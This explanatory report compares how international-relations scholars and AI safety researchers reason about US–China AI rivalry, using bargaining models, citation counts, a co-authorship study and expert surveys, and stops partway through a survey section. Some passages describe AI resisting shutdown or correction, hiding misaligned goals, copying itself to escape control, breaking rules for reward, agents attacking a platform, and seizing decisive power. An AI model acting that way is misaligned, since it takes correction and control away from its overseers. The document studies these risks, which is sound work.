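# Do foreign-policy experts and AI researchers engage with each other's ideas about great-power competition?

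## The two communities and how each explains great-power competition

Great-power competition is the rivalry between the strongest states over security, wealth and influence. Since the late 2010s the United States and China have competed over artificial intelligence (AI) in particular, and two professional communities try to explain where that competition leads. Foreign-policy experts mostly ask how a new technology changes the chances of war and the bargaining between governments, while researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI mostly ask how fast it will improve and whether anyone will be able to control it. If a Chinese laboratory catches up with an American one, foreign-policy experts can see an ordinary change in the balance of power where the AI researchers see a step towards catastrophe. Both groups advise governments, so it matters how much each understands and uses the other's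 ideas.

### Who belongs to each community

The foreign-policy establishment consists of the officials, former officials, think-tank analysts and scholars who shape or study a state's policy toward other countries. Most of those discussed here are American. The scholars work in international relations (IR), the academic field that studies how states and other actors compete, fight and cooperate. They develop general theories of why wars happen and test them against history. Officials have to make immediate decisions, such as what to tell an ally, and may use theory loosely or not at all.

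International relations scholars also disagree among themselves, so AI researchers won't find a single "IR view". Realists hold that states must look after their own safety and so can rarely trust one another, while neoliberals put more faith in international institutions. In *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, the Columbia University political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the two camps disagree about whether much of the conflict between states is unnecessary, given that states want security. Other scholars study how governments come to treat a subject as a security threat.

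The AI safety community consists of technical researchers and policy specialists who are mainly concerned with severe risks from advanced AI. The technical researchers train and test AI systems and look for ways to make them behave as intended. The policy specialists, who usually call their field AI governance, work on regulation, chip export controls and possible treaties. Some of them trained as political scientists. Many people who build AI belong to neither group.

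Much of the contact between the two fields comes from a few people with ties to both, which can make the fields look closer than they are. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, wrote with Ben Garfinkel on the balance between attack and defence for a 2021 collection on emerging technologies and international security. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, contributed to a 2025 collection from the think tank RAND alongside prominent IR scholars. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) combines an IR scholar's knowledge of nuclear history with two philosophers' knowledge of AI risk.

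### How foreign-policy experts reason

IR scholars begin with anarchy, meaning that no authority above states enforces agreements between them. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains the consequence with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, so their interests do not conflict. But a hunter who doubts his neighbour does better to chase a rabbit himself, and if he voices the doubt, he gives his neighbour a reason to doubt him too. Governments that would all like to disarm face the same difficulty, and their current leaders also cannot bind their successors.

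The security dilemma makes competition worse because the measures one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy of that size could also raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade, whatever the British intended. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* ranks Jervis's article on the dilemma among the most important international relations works of recent decades, partly because it shows how states with compatible goals can still end up at war.

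Jervis thought the security dilemma was less severe when governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when defending is easier than attacking. If defending is easier, a state can restore its safety by adding less than its rival added, so a build-up tends to die down. A state cannot wait for clear evidence of what its rival is doing when attack has the advantage, because by then it may have lost. The severity also depends heavily on how much a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. Americans argued about this in the dispute over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Both positions have advocates today in the debate over AI.

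Deterrence means preventing an action by making it look futile or too harmful to whoever takes it. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the threat of harm. A state that can still retaliate after a nuclear strike does not need to block the strike, since the attacker would be ruined anyway. Jervis counts this mutual vulnerability among the conditions that make cooperation easier.

James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thought that arguments from anarchy and the security dilemma left out the main puzzle, which is why two sides don't agree beforehand on the result they expect and avoid the losses of fighting. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1, A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cause them losses of cA and cB. A can expect p − cA from war, and B can expect 1 − p − cB. Any settlement that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB is therefore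 better for both than war. If A has a 60% chance of winning and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both.

Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still miss such a deal. One is private information combined with a motive to bluff. In 1904 Japan's leaders knew the strength of their army much better than the Russians did, but they could not simply announce it, because Russia had no reason to believe them and explaining their plans would have spoiled the surprise. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides like the deal now but one will have a reason to break it later. Large first-strike advantages create such a problem. If attacking rather than waiting raises one side's chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful division holds, because somebody always gains by attacking.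 Fearon doubted that there are pure historical cases of this. He thought first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of possible deals and so make other quarrels harder to settle.

The commitment problem that matters most for AI comes from shifts in power. Say that A's chance of winning a war is p₁ this year and will be p₂ from next year on, and that both states value each later year at a fraction δ of the one before. A cannot credibly promise to ignore its new strength. In Fearon's model B attacks now if

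δp₂ − p₁ > cB(1 − δ)².

If δ is 0.9, A's chances rise from 50% to 90%, and B's losses from fighting are 0.5, the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.005, so B attacks. B expects no invasion, but it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

If war is costly enough, A could demand the whole prize from next year on without provoking a fight, and the formula no longer applies. On a scale where holding the whole prize forever is worth 10, B would get 1 by giving way (everything this year, nothing afterwards) and 5 − cB by fighting, so it attacks only if war costs it less than 4. Nuclear weapons matter so much in the argument because they raise the cost of war to a level at which even a steep decline may be preferable to fighting.

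Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately. He also described another cause of war, in which a state fights because deterring its rival year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat once.

All of this makes the speed and size of a power shift crucial, and both depend partly on diffusion. Diffusion is the spread and productive use of a technology through an economy or armed force, as distinct from its invention. Armies take years to buy new equipment, reorganise around it and train people to use it. Analysts who stress diffusion, among them the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, therefore doubt that a laboratory breakthrough could move p very far in twelve months.

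### How AI safety researchers reason

AI safety researchers usually start from the pace of progress. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall and colleagues define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as proficiently as the most competent humans. Some writers use a less demanding definition. Because designing AI is a cognitive task, AGI could take over designing better AI, which could then do that work even faster. Researchers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. It might be driven by software improvements alone, or also by better chips and faster chip production. It could lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks.

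People disagree about whether this would happen in months, in decades or at all. Ideas still need experiments, factories and customers, an objection that applies the diffusion argument to economic growth. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued at length against the whole hypothesis.

If the explosion did happen fast, a small lead could become enormous. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the result a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The holder could be a state, a company or the AI system itself. The argument depends on how long the climb from AGI to superintelligence takes. A project six months ahead gains a great deal if the climb takes three months, but little if it takes ten years, because rivals can copy it, spy on it or catch up.

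Readers of the book noticed the weak points early. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group thread hosted by Katja Grace, one participant suggested that the American nuclear monopoly after 1945 was a decisive advantage that the United States chose not to use. Another doubted that it was decisive, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that very rapid change could bring such an advantage, especially if it surprised the world, but that otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He also thought, as a foreign-policy analyst might, that governments were more likely to seize a dominant AI company's assets than to lose a fight with it.

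According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that a superintelligent system might seize an opportunity that Washington let pass, because many restraints on humans would not apply to a machine. For example, people are reluctant to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it.

A race also creates a risk that arms-control scholars would not at first expect. Building AGI without much care is quicker than building it safely, so a developer who stops to test may lose the lead. Rendall and colleagues write that racing leaves less time and money for safety research, increases secrecy, and makes it harder for the United States and China to share safety findings. Even careful developers will disagree about what counts as safe, and if the boldest of them goes ahead, the outcome affects everyone else.

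In the worst case, they would have to live with loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and humans cannot regain control. This does not require malice. Training rewards an AI system for what it does but reveals little about why, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to hide it and resist correction. Rendall and colleagues cite recent cases of systems that knowingly broke rules to obtain reward, including the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. These cases show that the behaviour exists, but not that it would grow into a takeover. The researcher Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, thought it did not justify extreme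 confidence either that the existential risk was large or that there was none.

### One intelligence report, read twice

Suppose a government learns that its rival may be a year away from AGI and asks one analyst from each community for advice.

The foreign-policy analyst will first want to know how solid the report is and how AGI would change the military balance. Both are hard to establish. Analysts can count missiles from satellite images, but they cannot measure AI capability that way, and the rival has reasons both to exaggerate its progress and to hide it. This is a severe case of Fearon's private-information problem. The analyst will then ask whether the government's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles would survive an attack planned with AGI. If they would, the rival's lead may be unwelcome but not fatal. If they might not, the government faces a commitment problem, because the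 rival cannot credibly promise today not to use its future advantage. The options are then familiar: strengthen the deterrent, offer a bargain, sabotage the programme or, at the extreme, attack it.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that extreme: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage and cyberattacks might not work, and a war against a nuclear power over computing centres is hard to imagine. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that visible signs of an intelligence explosion could change leaders' minds.

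AI safety analysts, by contrast, first ask whether the rival's system can do AI research and, if so, how long it will take to produce something much more capable than itself. They also ask whether the system's developers know how to control it, and how many months of testing both sides will lose if their own government reacts by speeding up its programme.

The first analyst treats AGI as a possession that the rival either has or lacks, and assumes that a rival that has it will decide how to use it. Fearon's model does not allow for AGI acting on its own. An analyst who relies on the model will also tend to focus on the year of warning before AGI, though the months after it may matter more. The second analyst may say little about how a frightened government behaves. She needs to explain why a government should slow down if it doubts that its rival will. When she describes a decisive advantage,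 she can pass too quickly over hidden submarines, allies and the years it takes to re-equip an army. If she tells ministers that the rival is about to gain control of the world, she may also be giving them the best available argument for a preventive attack.

The two communities differ most clearly on how much a rival's promises could help. If the rival could somehow guarantee that it would never use AGI to coerce anyone, the foreign-policy analyst's commitment problem would be solved. The guarantee would do almost nothing to address the AI safety analyst's concern, because that analyst doubts that the rival can guarantee how its AGI will behave.

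### Four grades of engagement

To compare cases like these, this report grades engagement by how far a person or document uses the other community's ideas. The four grades are naming those ideas, borrowing a term, applying a theory together with its conditions, and revising one's own view because of it. The scale is this report's own, and neither field uses it.

Rendall and colleagues remark that the usual arguments for expecting AI to seek power resemble realist theory about states. The observation is good, but they do not develop the comparison far, and little in their argument depends on it.

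People who borrow a term can use it without the reasoning behind it. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. The commission adopted the AI researchers' term and their sense of the stakes, but its recommendation left out their worry that a race could leave nobody in control.

Applying a theory, the third grade, means asking whether its conditions hold in the new case. Rendall and colleagues do this for preventive war when they ask whether leaders would believe in the power shift, whether an attack could succeed, and how nuclear weapons affect the risks of attacking. The example of the first grade comes from the same article. Grades apply to individual uses of an idea, so one author can receive several.

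The fourth grade requires a person to have changed their position. Agreeing with the other side is not enough, since the person may have held that view all along. A deterrence scholar would reach this grade if she had written that nuclear arsenals make any lead in AI tolerable, then withdrew or narrowed the claim because she came to think a rival might lose control of its system. An AI researcher would reach it if he gave up a plan for one country to dominate AI after working through how other countries would respond.

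### From separate literatures to contact

Before 2017 the two literatures developed largely apart. On the AI side, Stephen Omohundro described in 2008 the drives he expected advanced AI to have, the philosopher David Chalmers analysed the intelligence explosion in 2010, and Bostrom's book followed in 2014. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of an AI race in 2016 in *AI & Society*, a journal few IR scholars read. On the IR side, Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne were early exceptions, with a 2016 article on AI in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. In July 2017 the Chinese government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the subject became harder for IR scholars to ignore. Michael Horowitz wrote on AI and the balance of power in 2018, and Graham Allison on a "clash of AI superpowers" in 2020. Most IR work on AI dealt with narrow AI, meaning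 systems limited to particular tasks such as guiding a drone or sorting images. Maurizio Tinnirello applied a realist theory to superintelligence in 2019, but he published the essay in a collection on AI safety.

The two communities came into closer contact after Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, a long online essay that discussed AGI in the language of national security. He argued that the United States had to stay well ahead of China, partly so that it could use some of its lead to work on safety and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume that China would not attack first, that Washington could then intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses, and that an American government would care about safety once it had won. These are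 largely IR objections that a reader of Fearon would have raised. The commission made its Manhattan Project recommendation later that year. In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published a strategy for superintelligence that drew on deterrence, and Fearon himself wrote on AGI and nuclear weapons for the RAND collection. By then the two sides were writing about the same scenarios, but Rendall and colleagues judged in 2026 that IR scholars who studied AI and war had concentrated overwhelmingly on narrow AI.

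## What each side's published research takes from the other

Rendall and colleagues judged that IR scholars who study AI concentrate overwhelmingly on narrow AI, but they gave no count to support this. They also had a motive to say so, since an article about superintelligence looks more useful if the rest of the field has neglected the subject. Two surveys of the IR literature from 2024 can be used to check their claim.

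### What IR scholars write about AI

Ingvild Bode, who directs the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, asked in *AI Technologies and International Relations* whether IR scholars need new concepts for AI or can use existing ones. Bode found four established themes. Strategy scholars ask how AI will affect the balance of power and whether competition over it will become an arms race. Others study how to govern AI, how states use it to spread disinformation, and which tasks people may ethically hand to machines, especially in war.

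The strategists change their theories least. They take an existing idea, such as Jervis's security dilemma, and add AI to the list of things that make a state strong. Bode observes that they tend to treat technology either as a neutral tool or as a force with its own momentum, to which states can only adapt. Neither view encourages research into how engineers build AI systems or why those systems sometimes behave in unintended ways. Scholars of governance and disinformation also rely on older concepts, though they borrow more from neighbouring fields. Writers on ethics ask most openly whether the old concepts still work.

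Bode also describes three newer lines of research that extend the field's ideas. Some scholars study technologies as products of the societies that make them, which IR had long neglected. Others argue that talk of an AI arms race hides chances to cooperate. A third group wants IR to study technology companies and the poorer countries of the Global South as well as the great powers. Bode writes that where no effective international rules exist, the people who design and use AI systems end up setting the standards.

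None of these seven lines of research concerns AGI. The ethicists ask how humans can keep control, but mostly of weapons and of software that advises commanders.

*AI IR* (Baele, Bukhari and colleagues, 2024), a collection of essays in the journal *International Studies Review*, examines grand claims about an AI revolution in world politics. Its introduction, Baele and Bukhari's *Charting AI IR*, opens with a survey of 480 AI researchers. Of these, 73% thought AI automation was likely to transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. Over a third thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.

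Baele and Bukhari then sort IR research into work on war, on international law and norms, and on strategy. They conclude that AI mostly deepens existing gaps and rivalries, because the countries and companies that gain most from it are largely those that already dominate. They warn that automated command systems could escalate a nuclear crisis, which is the closest they come to explaining the feared catastrophe. They don't describe anyone losing control of a system more capable than its makers. Because they name the AI researchers' worry but don't pursue it, their work falls in the first grade on the scale of engagement set out earlier.

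Baele and Bukhari report a dispute that bears on decisive strategic advantage. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan suggested in 2017 that a state with a decisive lead in AI-assisted decision-making might act more aggressively. Michael Horowitz and others make the diffusion argument, that AI is spreading through the civilian economy too quickly for a first mover to gain much. Baele and Bukhari don't weigh that argument against the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

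Both surveys therefore support Rendall and colleagues' claim, but their coverage ends in the first half of 2024, and Rendall and colleagues cite several exceptions. Besides the essays by Tinnirello and Fearon, they list a 2024 article by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh on controlling superintelligence, Sarah Kreps's 2025 paper on AGI for RAND, and Paul Scharre's chapter on "the AGI moment" in a 2026 collection on the geopolitics of AI. These works came out in edited collections and an online quarterly, none in an established IR journal. The claim looks right about journals up to 2024 and less right about edited collections since then.

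Some IR scholars deliberately stay away from the subject. In 2024 the *RUSI Journal*, published by a British defence think tank, ran *Analytical Frameworks and the Geopolitics of AI*, a set of short essays by Payne, Watts and colleagues on whether AI requires rethinking IR or the hype will fade. Tom Watts contributed *Why International Relations Scholars Should Approach AI with Caution*. In *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, Joe Burton argued that existing theories were a good starting point but that IR scholars should spend as much time reading computer science journals as their own. His example was data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data an AI system learns from. Computer scientists have written a great deal about how to do it, but almost nobody has written about its political causes and consequences.

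Burton is much less curious about superintelligence. He argues that talk of an existential threat from general AI serves political and commercial purposes, such as raising money for military AI projects. He may well be right about that, but the threat could still be real, and judging whether it is would take the kind of technical reading he recommends.

### What writers on AI risk take from IR

The papers on AI racing that Rendall and colleagues cite cover many of the subjects that foreign-policy experts study. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), for example, discusses preventive war, the danger of dictatorship at home and the verification of treaties, as well as loss of control. Nuclear history is especially popular. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, looking for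 lessons about powerful technologies in general.

The case for cooperation on AI now draws on a lesson from that history. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Two philosophers, Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung, brought the episode into the debate about AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains if its rival loses control of an AI system, so even competing states have an incentive to share methods of keeping control. The precedent is imperfect because a lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more powerful, whereas a technique that makes an AI system do what its owner wants may also make it more useful. Sharing such a technique might therefore strengthen a rival.

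Other writers have applied IR theory to relations between humans and AI. Rendall and colleagues cite Simon Goldstein and Wolfhart Totschnig, among others, when they describe a security dilemma between people who fear that an AI system will gain power over them and a system that expects them to shut it down. Each might have reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. Jervis's distinction between defensive and offensive measures makes this case look worse than most rivalries between states. A system that copies itself onto other computers both protects itself from being switched off and escapes human control, and an observer could not tell which it was trying to do.

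Rendall and colleagues similarly take from Tinnirello's essay the idea that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace the anarchy between states with a hierarchy. They add that if nobody can control the superintelligence, it may end up at the top of the hierarchy itself. They also apply IR to the AI industry. The political scientist Jack Snyder has studied how groups with privileged access to information and a narrow interest in confrontation come to exaggerate foreign threats, and Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance in technology companies' lobbying about China. These uses go beyond borrowed vocabulary, because the theory changes what the researchers expect to happen or whom they believe.

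A writer can also apply IR theory carefully and still miss the AI researchers' main concern. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max 2025) starts from the old distinction between high politics (security and survival) and low politics (trade and other routine business). Max follows Tom Casier's later version, which holds that politicians decide which subjects belong in which category. Casier's evidence was that the European Union and Russia kept trading energy while their security relations collapsed. Max infers that governments may cooperate on technical standards for commercial AGI ("low-AGI") while competing in secret over military AGI ("high-AGI"). He expects cooperation on low-AGI to build little trust over high-AGI, because leaders think about distant rivals in abstract terms that everyday cooperation does not change.

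That is a useful warning to anyone who hopes joint safety research will calm a military rivalry. But Max describes state-run AGI as tending towards predictable, closed systems built for control, and many AI safety researchers doubt that anyone knows how to build such a system at that level of capability. If they are right, both of his kinds of AGI carry a risk that his categories leave out, which is that their developers may be unable to control them.

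### A count of references

Reference lists are a rougher but more systematic measure. The counts below were compiled for this report. A work counts as IR if its author is a scholar of international relations or war, wherever it was published. The AI column includes technical papers, writing on AI governance, and philosophy about AI and catastrophic risk. Each work counts once per row, however often it is cited there.

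| Text | Works cited | IR | AI and AI risk | Policy, press and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendall and colleagues, section on the balance of power | 33 | 11 | 17 | 5 |
| Rendall and colleagues, section on why AI might escape control | 59 | 3 | 50 | 6 |
| Rendall and colleagues, section on racing and loss of control | 31 | 0 | 24 | 7 |
| Burton, whole essay | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Max, section on theory | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

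Rendall and colleagues cite plenty of IR when they discuss the balance of power, but they rely heavily on one book, James Johnson's *AI and the Bomb*, which appears in 13 of that section's 28 notes. When they discuss the control of AI, they use only three IR works, including Rendall's own article on nuclear history and Fearon's RAND essay, which they cite to disagree with it.

The zero in the third row is the most informative number. The two literatures should overlap on races between states that end in loss of control, but an article with an IR scholar as its first author cites nothing from IR on the subject. This is consistent with the claim that IR scholars haven't studied the question, but it could also mean that the authors didn't look very hard.

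A reference list doesn't show how carefully someone read a work or whether it changed their mind, and it omits whatever they read but chose not to cite. Fearon's essay counts as much as a source the authors rely on. Another reader would put a few works in different columns, and three publications are too few to be a representative sample, so they serve only as examples.

The lists do show which AI researchers the IR scholars read. The four AI works Burton cites are a technical paper on data poisoning and three studies of bias, exploitation and inequality. Bode takes her definition of AI from a podcast interview with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias and her criticism of the AI safety movement. In Bode's account of the four established themes, the works closest to the AI safety community are a 2018 research agenda by Dafoe and a review of proposed international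 AI institutions by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos. These two IR scholars do read about AI outside their own field, but they mostly read the AI ethics community, which studies present harms such as discrimination and has its own uneasy relationship with AI safety.

### Mapping the distance between fields

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured that relationship by who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for safety and ethics keywords and had a language model check the selection, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and anything between as mixed. Their author network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two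 papers.

They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. They also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. If Anna has written with Ben, and Ben with Carla, the chain from Anna to Carla runs through Ben. The 1% of authors with the most collaborators were on 58.0% of these chains.

Roytburg and Miller's own checks weaken that figure as evidence that a handful of people connect the two fields. When they kept the network as it was and shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the paths. Prolific authors link almost any two groups in a network like this one, so only about five points of the 58 have to do with the divide. When they scrambled who had written with whom but kept each author's number of collaborators, the share fell to 38.3%. They also report that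 the top 1%'s share drops to zero once the 100 best-connected authors are removed, but the same happens in both randomised versions.

Their test of how many pairs of researchers a short chain can connect gives better evidence of a divide. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The gap is real, though less dramatic than the headline number. The divide also exists within individual careers, since 51% of the researchers in the network had matched both sets of keywords.

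A researcher could use the same method to map co-authors across IR and AI safety, but would have to adapt it. The AI papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection have about three authors for every paper. IR scholars often write alone, and eight of the eleven IR works in Rendall and colleagues' balance-of-power section have a single author. The map would make IR scholars look cut off from each other as well as from AI researchers. They also publish in journals and books, which a search of conference papers would miss.

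Citations would suit this case better. Roytburg and Miller avoided them because people cite for many reasons, and Fearon's essay shows the problem. Somebody would have to read a sample of the citing passages and judge whether each one names an idea, borrows a term or applies a theory. The comparison with shuffled labels would still be essential, because without it contact between the fields would appear to depend on any small group of prolific authors. Removing a few people with ties to both fields, such as Dafoe and Miles Brundage, would then test how much the contact depends on them.

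### Why the two literatures stay apart

Slow publication is the simplest explanation, but it can account for a delay of only a year or two, not ten years of near-silence after Bostrom's book. The *AI IR* essays appeared in May 2024, eighteen months after the release of ChatGPT, and Baele and Bukhari still illustrate recent progress with go, protein folding and the board game Diplomacy. But Rendall and colleagues cite newspaper reports from September in an article that went online in October 2026.

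The two communities also publish in different places. In Rendall and colleagues' section on the balance of power, nine of the 17 AI works are unpublished papers or blog posts, compared with none of the 11 IR works. An IR scholar who looks only at journals and university presses will miss much of what AI safety researchers write. This difference explains less about what AI researchers take from IR, because nothing similar keeps them away from its published books and articles. Nor does it fully explain what IR scholars take from AI research, as Bode's use of a podcast shows.

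Academic incentives might matter more on the AI side. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that AI research rewards novelty and quick publication, which leads people to undervalue rare but extreme risks. In a pilot study of ten papers on making AI systems safe, he found none that cited an independent check of its central claim by another team. The sample was very small and he coded every paper himself, and he estimates that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie did not study whether AI researchers use political science, but a plausible extension of his argument is that if they have little reason to check each other's experiments, they probably have even less reason to read about the causes of preventive war.

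Bode remarks that academic publishing encourages scholars to propose new concepts. This incentive should draw ambitious IR scholars to AGI, since so few of their colleagues have written about it.

Doubt about AGI best explains the pattern. When Bode and Burton looked outside their discipline for ideas about AI, they chose mainly writers who distrust the hype. Past experience gives IR scholars some reason for their doubt. In the *AI IR* collection, Christopher Whyte, Scott Cuomo and Benjamin Jensen recall that early IR work on cyber conflict reasoned from the technical features of computer networks, with little evidence of what states did with them. Slogans such as "cyber Pearl Harbor" date from that period, and the three fear that "killer robots" will be the next one. They want scholars to study how armies and institutions adopt AI, which they expect to matter more than the technology itself.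 Their advice makes sense for a technology that people choose to adopt, but it is little help in studying one that might act against its owners.

Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. The difficulty of defining superintelligence is therefore no reason to dismiss the risk, but their answer leaves open what IR scholars should study instead. The field's own history may help more. Baele and Bukhari expect AI to matter to IR about as much as nuclear technology did in the 1940s and 1950s, and the strategists of those years built theories of deterrence around a kind of war that nobody had fought.

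## What surveys show about each side's knowledge and beliefs

Surveys suggest that the foreign-policy experts who answer them generally don't think AGI is a long way off, even though doubt about AGI may keep IR scholars from writing about it. Most of these respondents are practitioners rather than professors, and the organisations that ran the surveys recruited mainly from their own contacts. The results therefore show what an interested part of the foreign-policy establishment believes, but not how common those beliefs are in the rest of it.

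### When foreign-policy experts expect AGI

The most detailed evidence comes from a survey of 111 people in US national security by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. It ran between 30 April and 15 July 2026, just before several serious AI incidents became public. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of respondents had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Some were retired generals or former under secretaries. Respondents' median best guess for the arrival of AGI, defined as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. They typically expected superintelligence about five years after AGI, although 20 thought it would never follow.

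These respondents already knew a good deal about AI. Of them, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form, and 55% named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in their section on limitations that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. The foreword says the sample's size was meant to keep it from being "overly biased in either direction", but a larger sample from the same network has the same bias.

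The Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, surveyed a broader group of 447 strategists and forecasters from 72 countries in November and December 2025 (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, *Welcome to 2036*, 2026). According to the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), they too came from the organisation's own network, but the questions ranged from NATO to cryptocurrency, so an interest in AI was not the main reason to take part. Even so, 58% believed that by 2036 the world would have AGI, defined in the survey as a system "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task".

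Most respondents (56%) expected AI to have a positive effect on global affairs over the next decade, while 32% expected a negative one. They were much more pessimistic about war, with 70% expecting China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years and more than 40% expecting another world war. Aylward and colleagues discuss the two subjects under separate headings, without mentioning AGI in their account of a war over Taiwan or war in their account of AGI. Yet most respondents expected both AGI and an attack on Taiwan within the same decade. If both forecasts are right, it matters which happens first, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

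### Loss of control and the risk of catastrophe

IST also asked its respondents to estimate the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) misreports this result in its publicity. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), says that 33% of respondents "expected that scenario to occur", and its summary page for the survey repeats the mistake. The 33% is the median probability that respondents gave to losing control. The share who thought it more likely than not must lie between a quarter and a half, since at least a quarter answered 75% or more and half answered 33% or less. At the launch event, Mariami Tkeshelashvili went further and said that respondents were "very confident" that AI would escape human control within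 the decade, which a median of 33% does not support. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, printed the remark without correcting it.

Another speaker at the event, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said that 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing biological weapons. In the report, 33% thought so, and another 37% expected it within two to three years. Only 25 respondents took that part of the survey.

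Respondents were less worried about mass death than about losing control of AI. 87% put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 10% or more, but only 26% gave a chance that high to an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050. A majority put the risk of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Part of the difference may come from people who gave a number for control but declined to give one for catastrophe. But many respondents seem to have imagined a loss of control that the world survives fairly well, such as a rogue program doing damage on a network or officials slowly handing their judgement over to software.

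This is milder than what AI safety researchers usually mean by the term. The press release describes the scenario as AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it". If respondents had that description in mind, they thought AI could escape permanently without killing very many people. That view is coherent, and some AI researchers may share it, but it needs an argument for why a system that nobody can correct would stay fairly harmless. Respondents who had no such argument may have adopted the term "loss of control" without the reasoning that leads AI safety researchers to fear it.

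IST's most publicised figure compares the risk people expect with the risk they would tolerate. Respondents chose a range for the probability of the ten-million-death catastrophe, and another for the highest probability that society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% put both in the same range, and 39% put the risk in a lower range. IST adds the first two groups and reports that 61% judged the risk to be at or above their own limit.

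The 61% is accurate, but it represents about 34 people, fewer than a third of the full sample. The foreword nevertheless attributes the view to "a majority of respondents". Elsewhere Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that most experts think the risk already exceeds their limit, but even among the 56, only 45% think so. The answers of people who chose the same range twice are also hard to interpret, since someone who chose "one percent to under five percent" for both might think the real risk is 2% and tolerate 4%. The result still deserves attention because some experienced officials, though it's uncertain how many, apparently support, or at least work within, a policy whose risks they consider unacceptable.

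### Who will be able to build frontier AI

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, surveyed people about "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced AI at the time, rather than about AGI. From 30 April to 16 June 2026, CFR emailed the survey to its individual and corporate members and to foreign-policy institutes in a network it runs. It received 362 responses, of which 237 covered every section.

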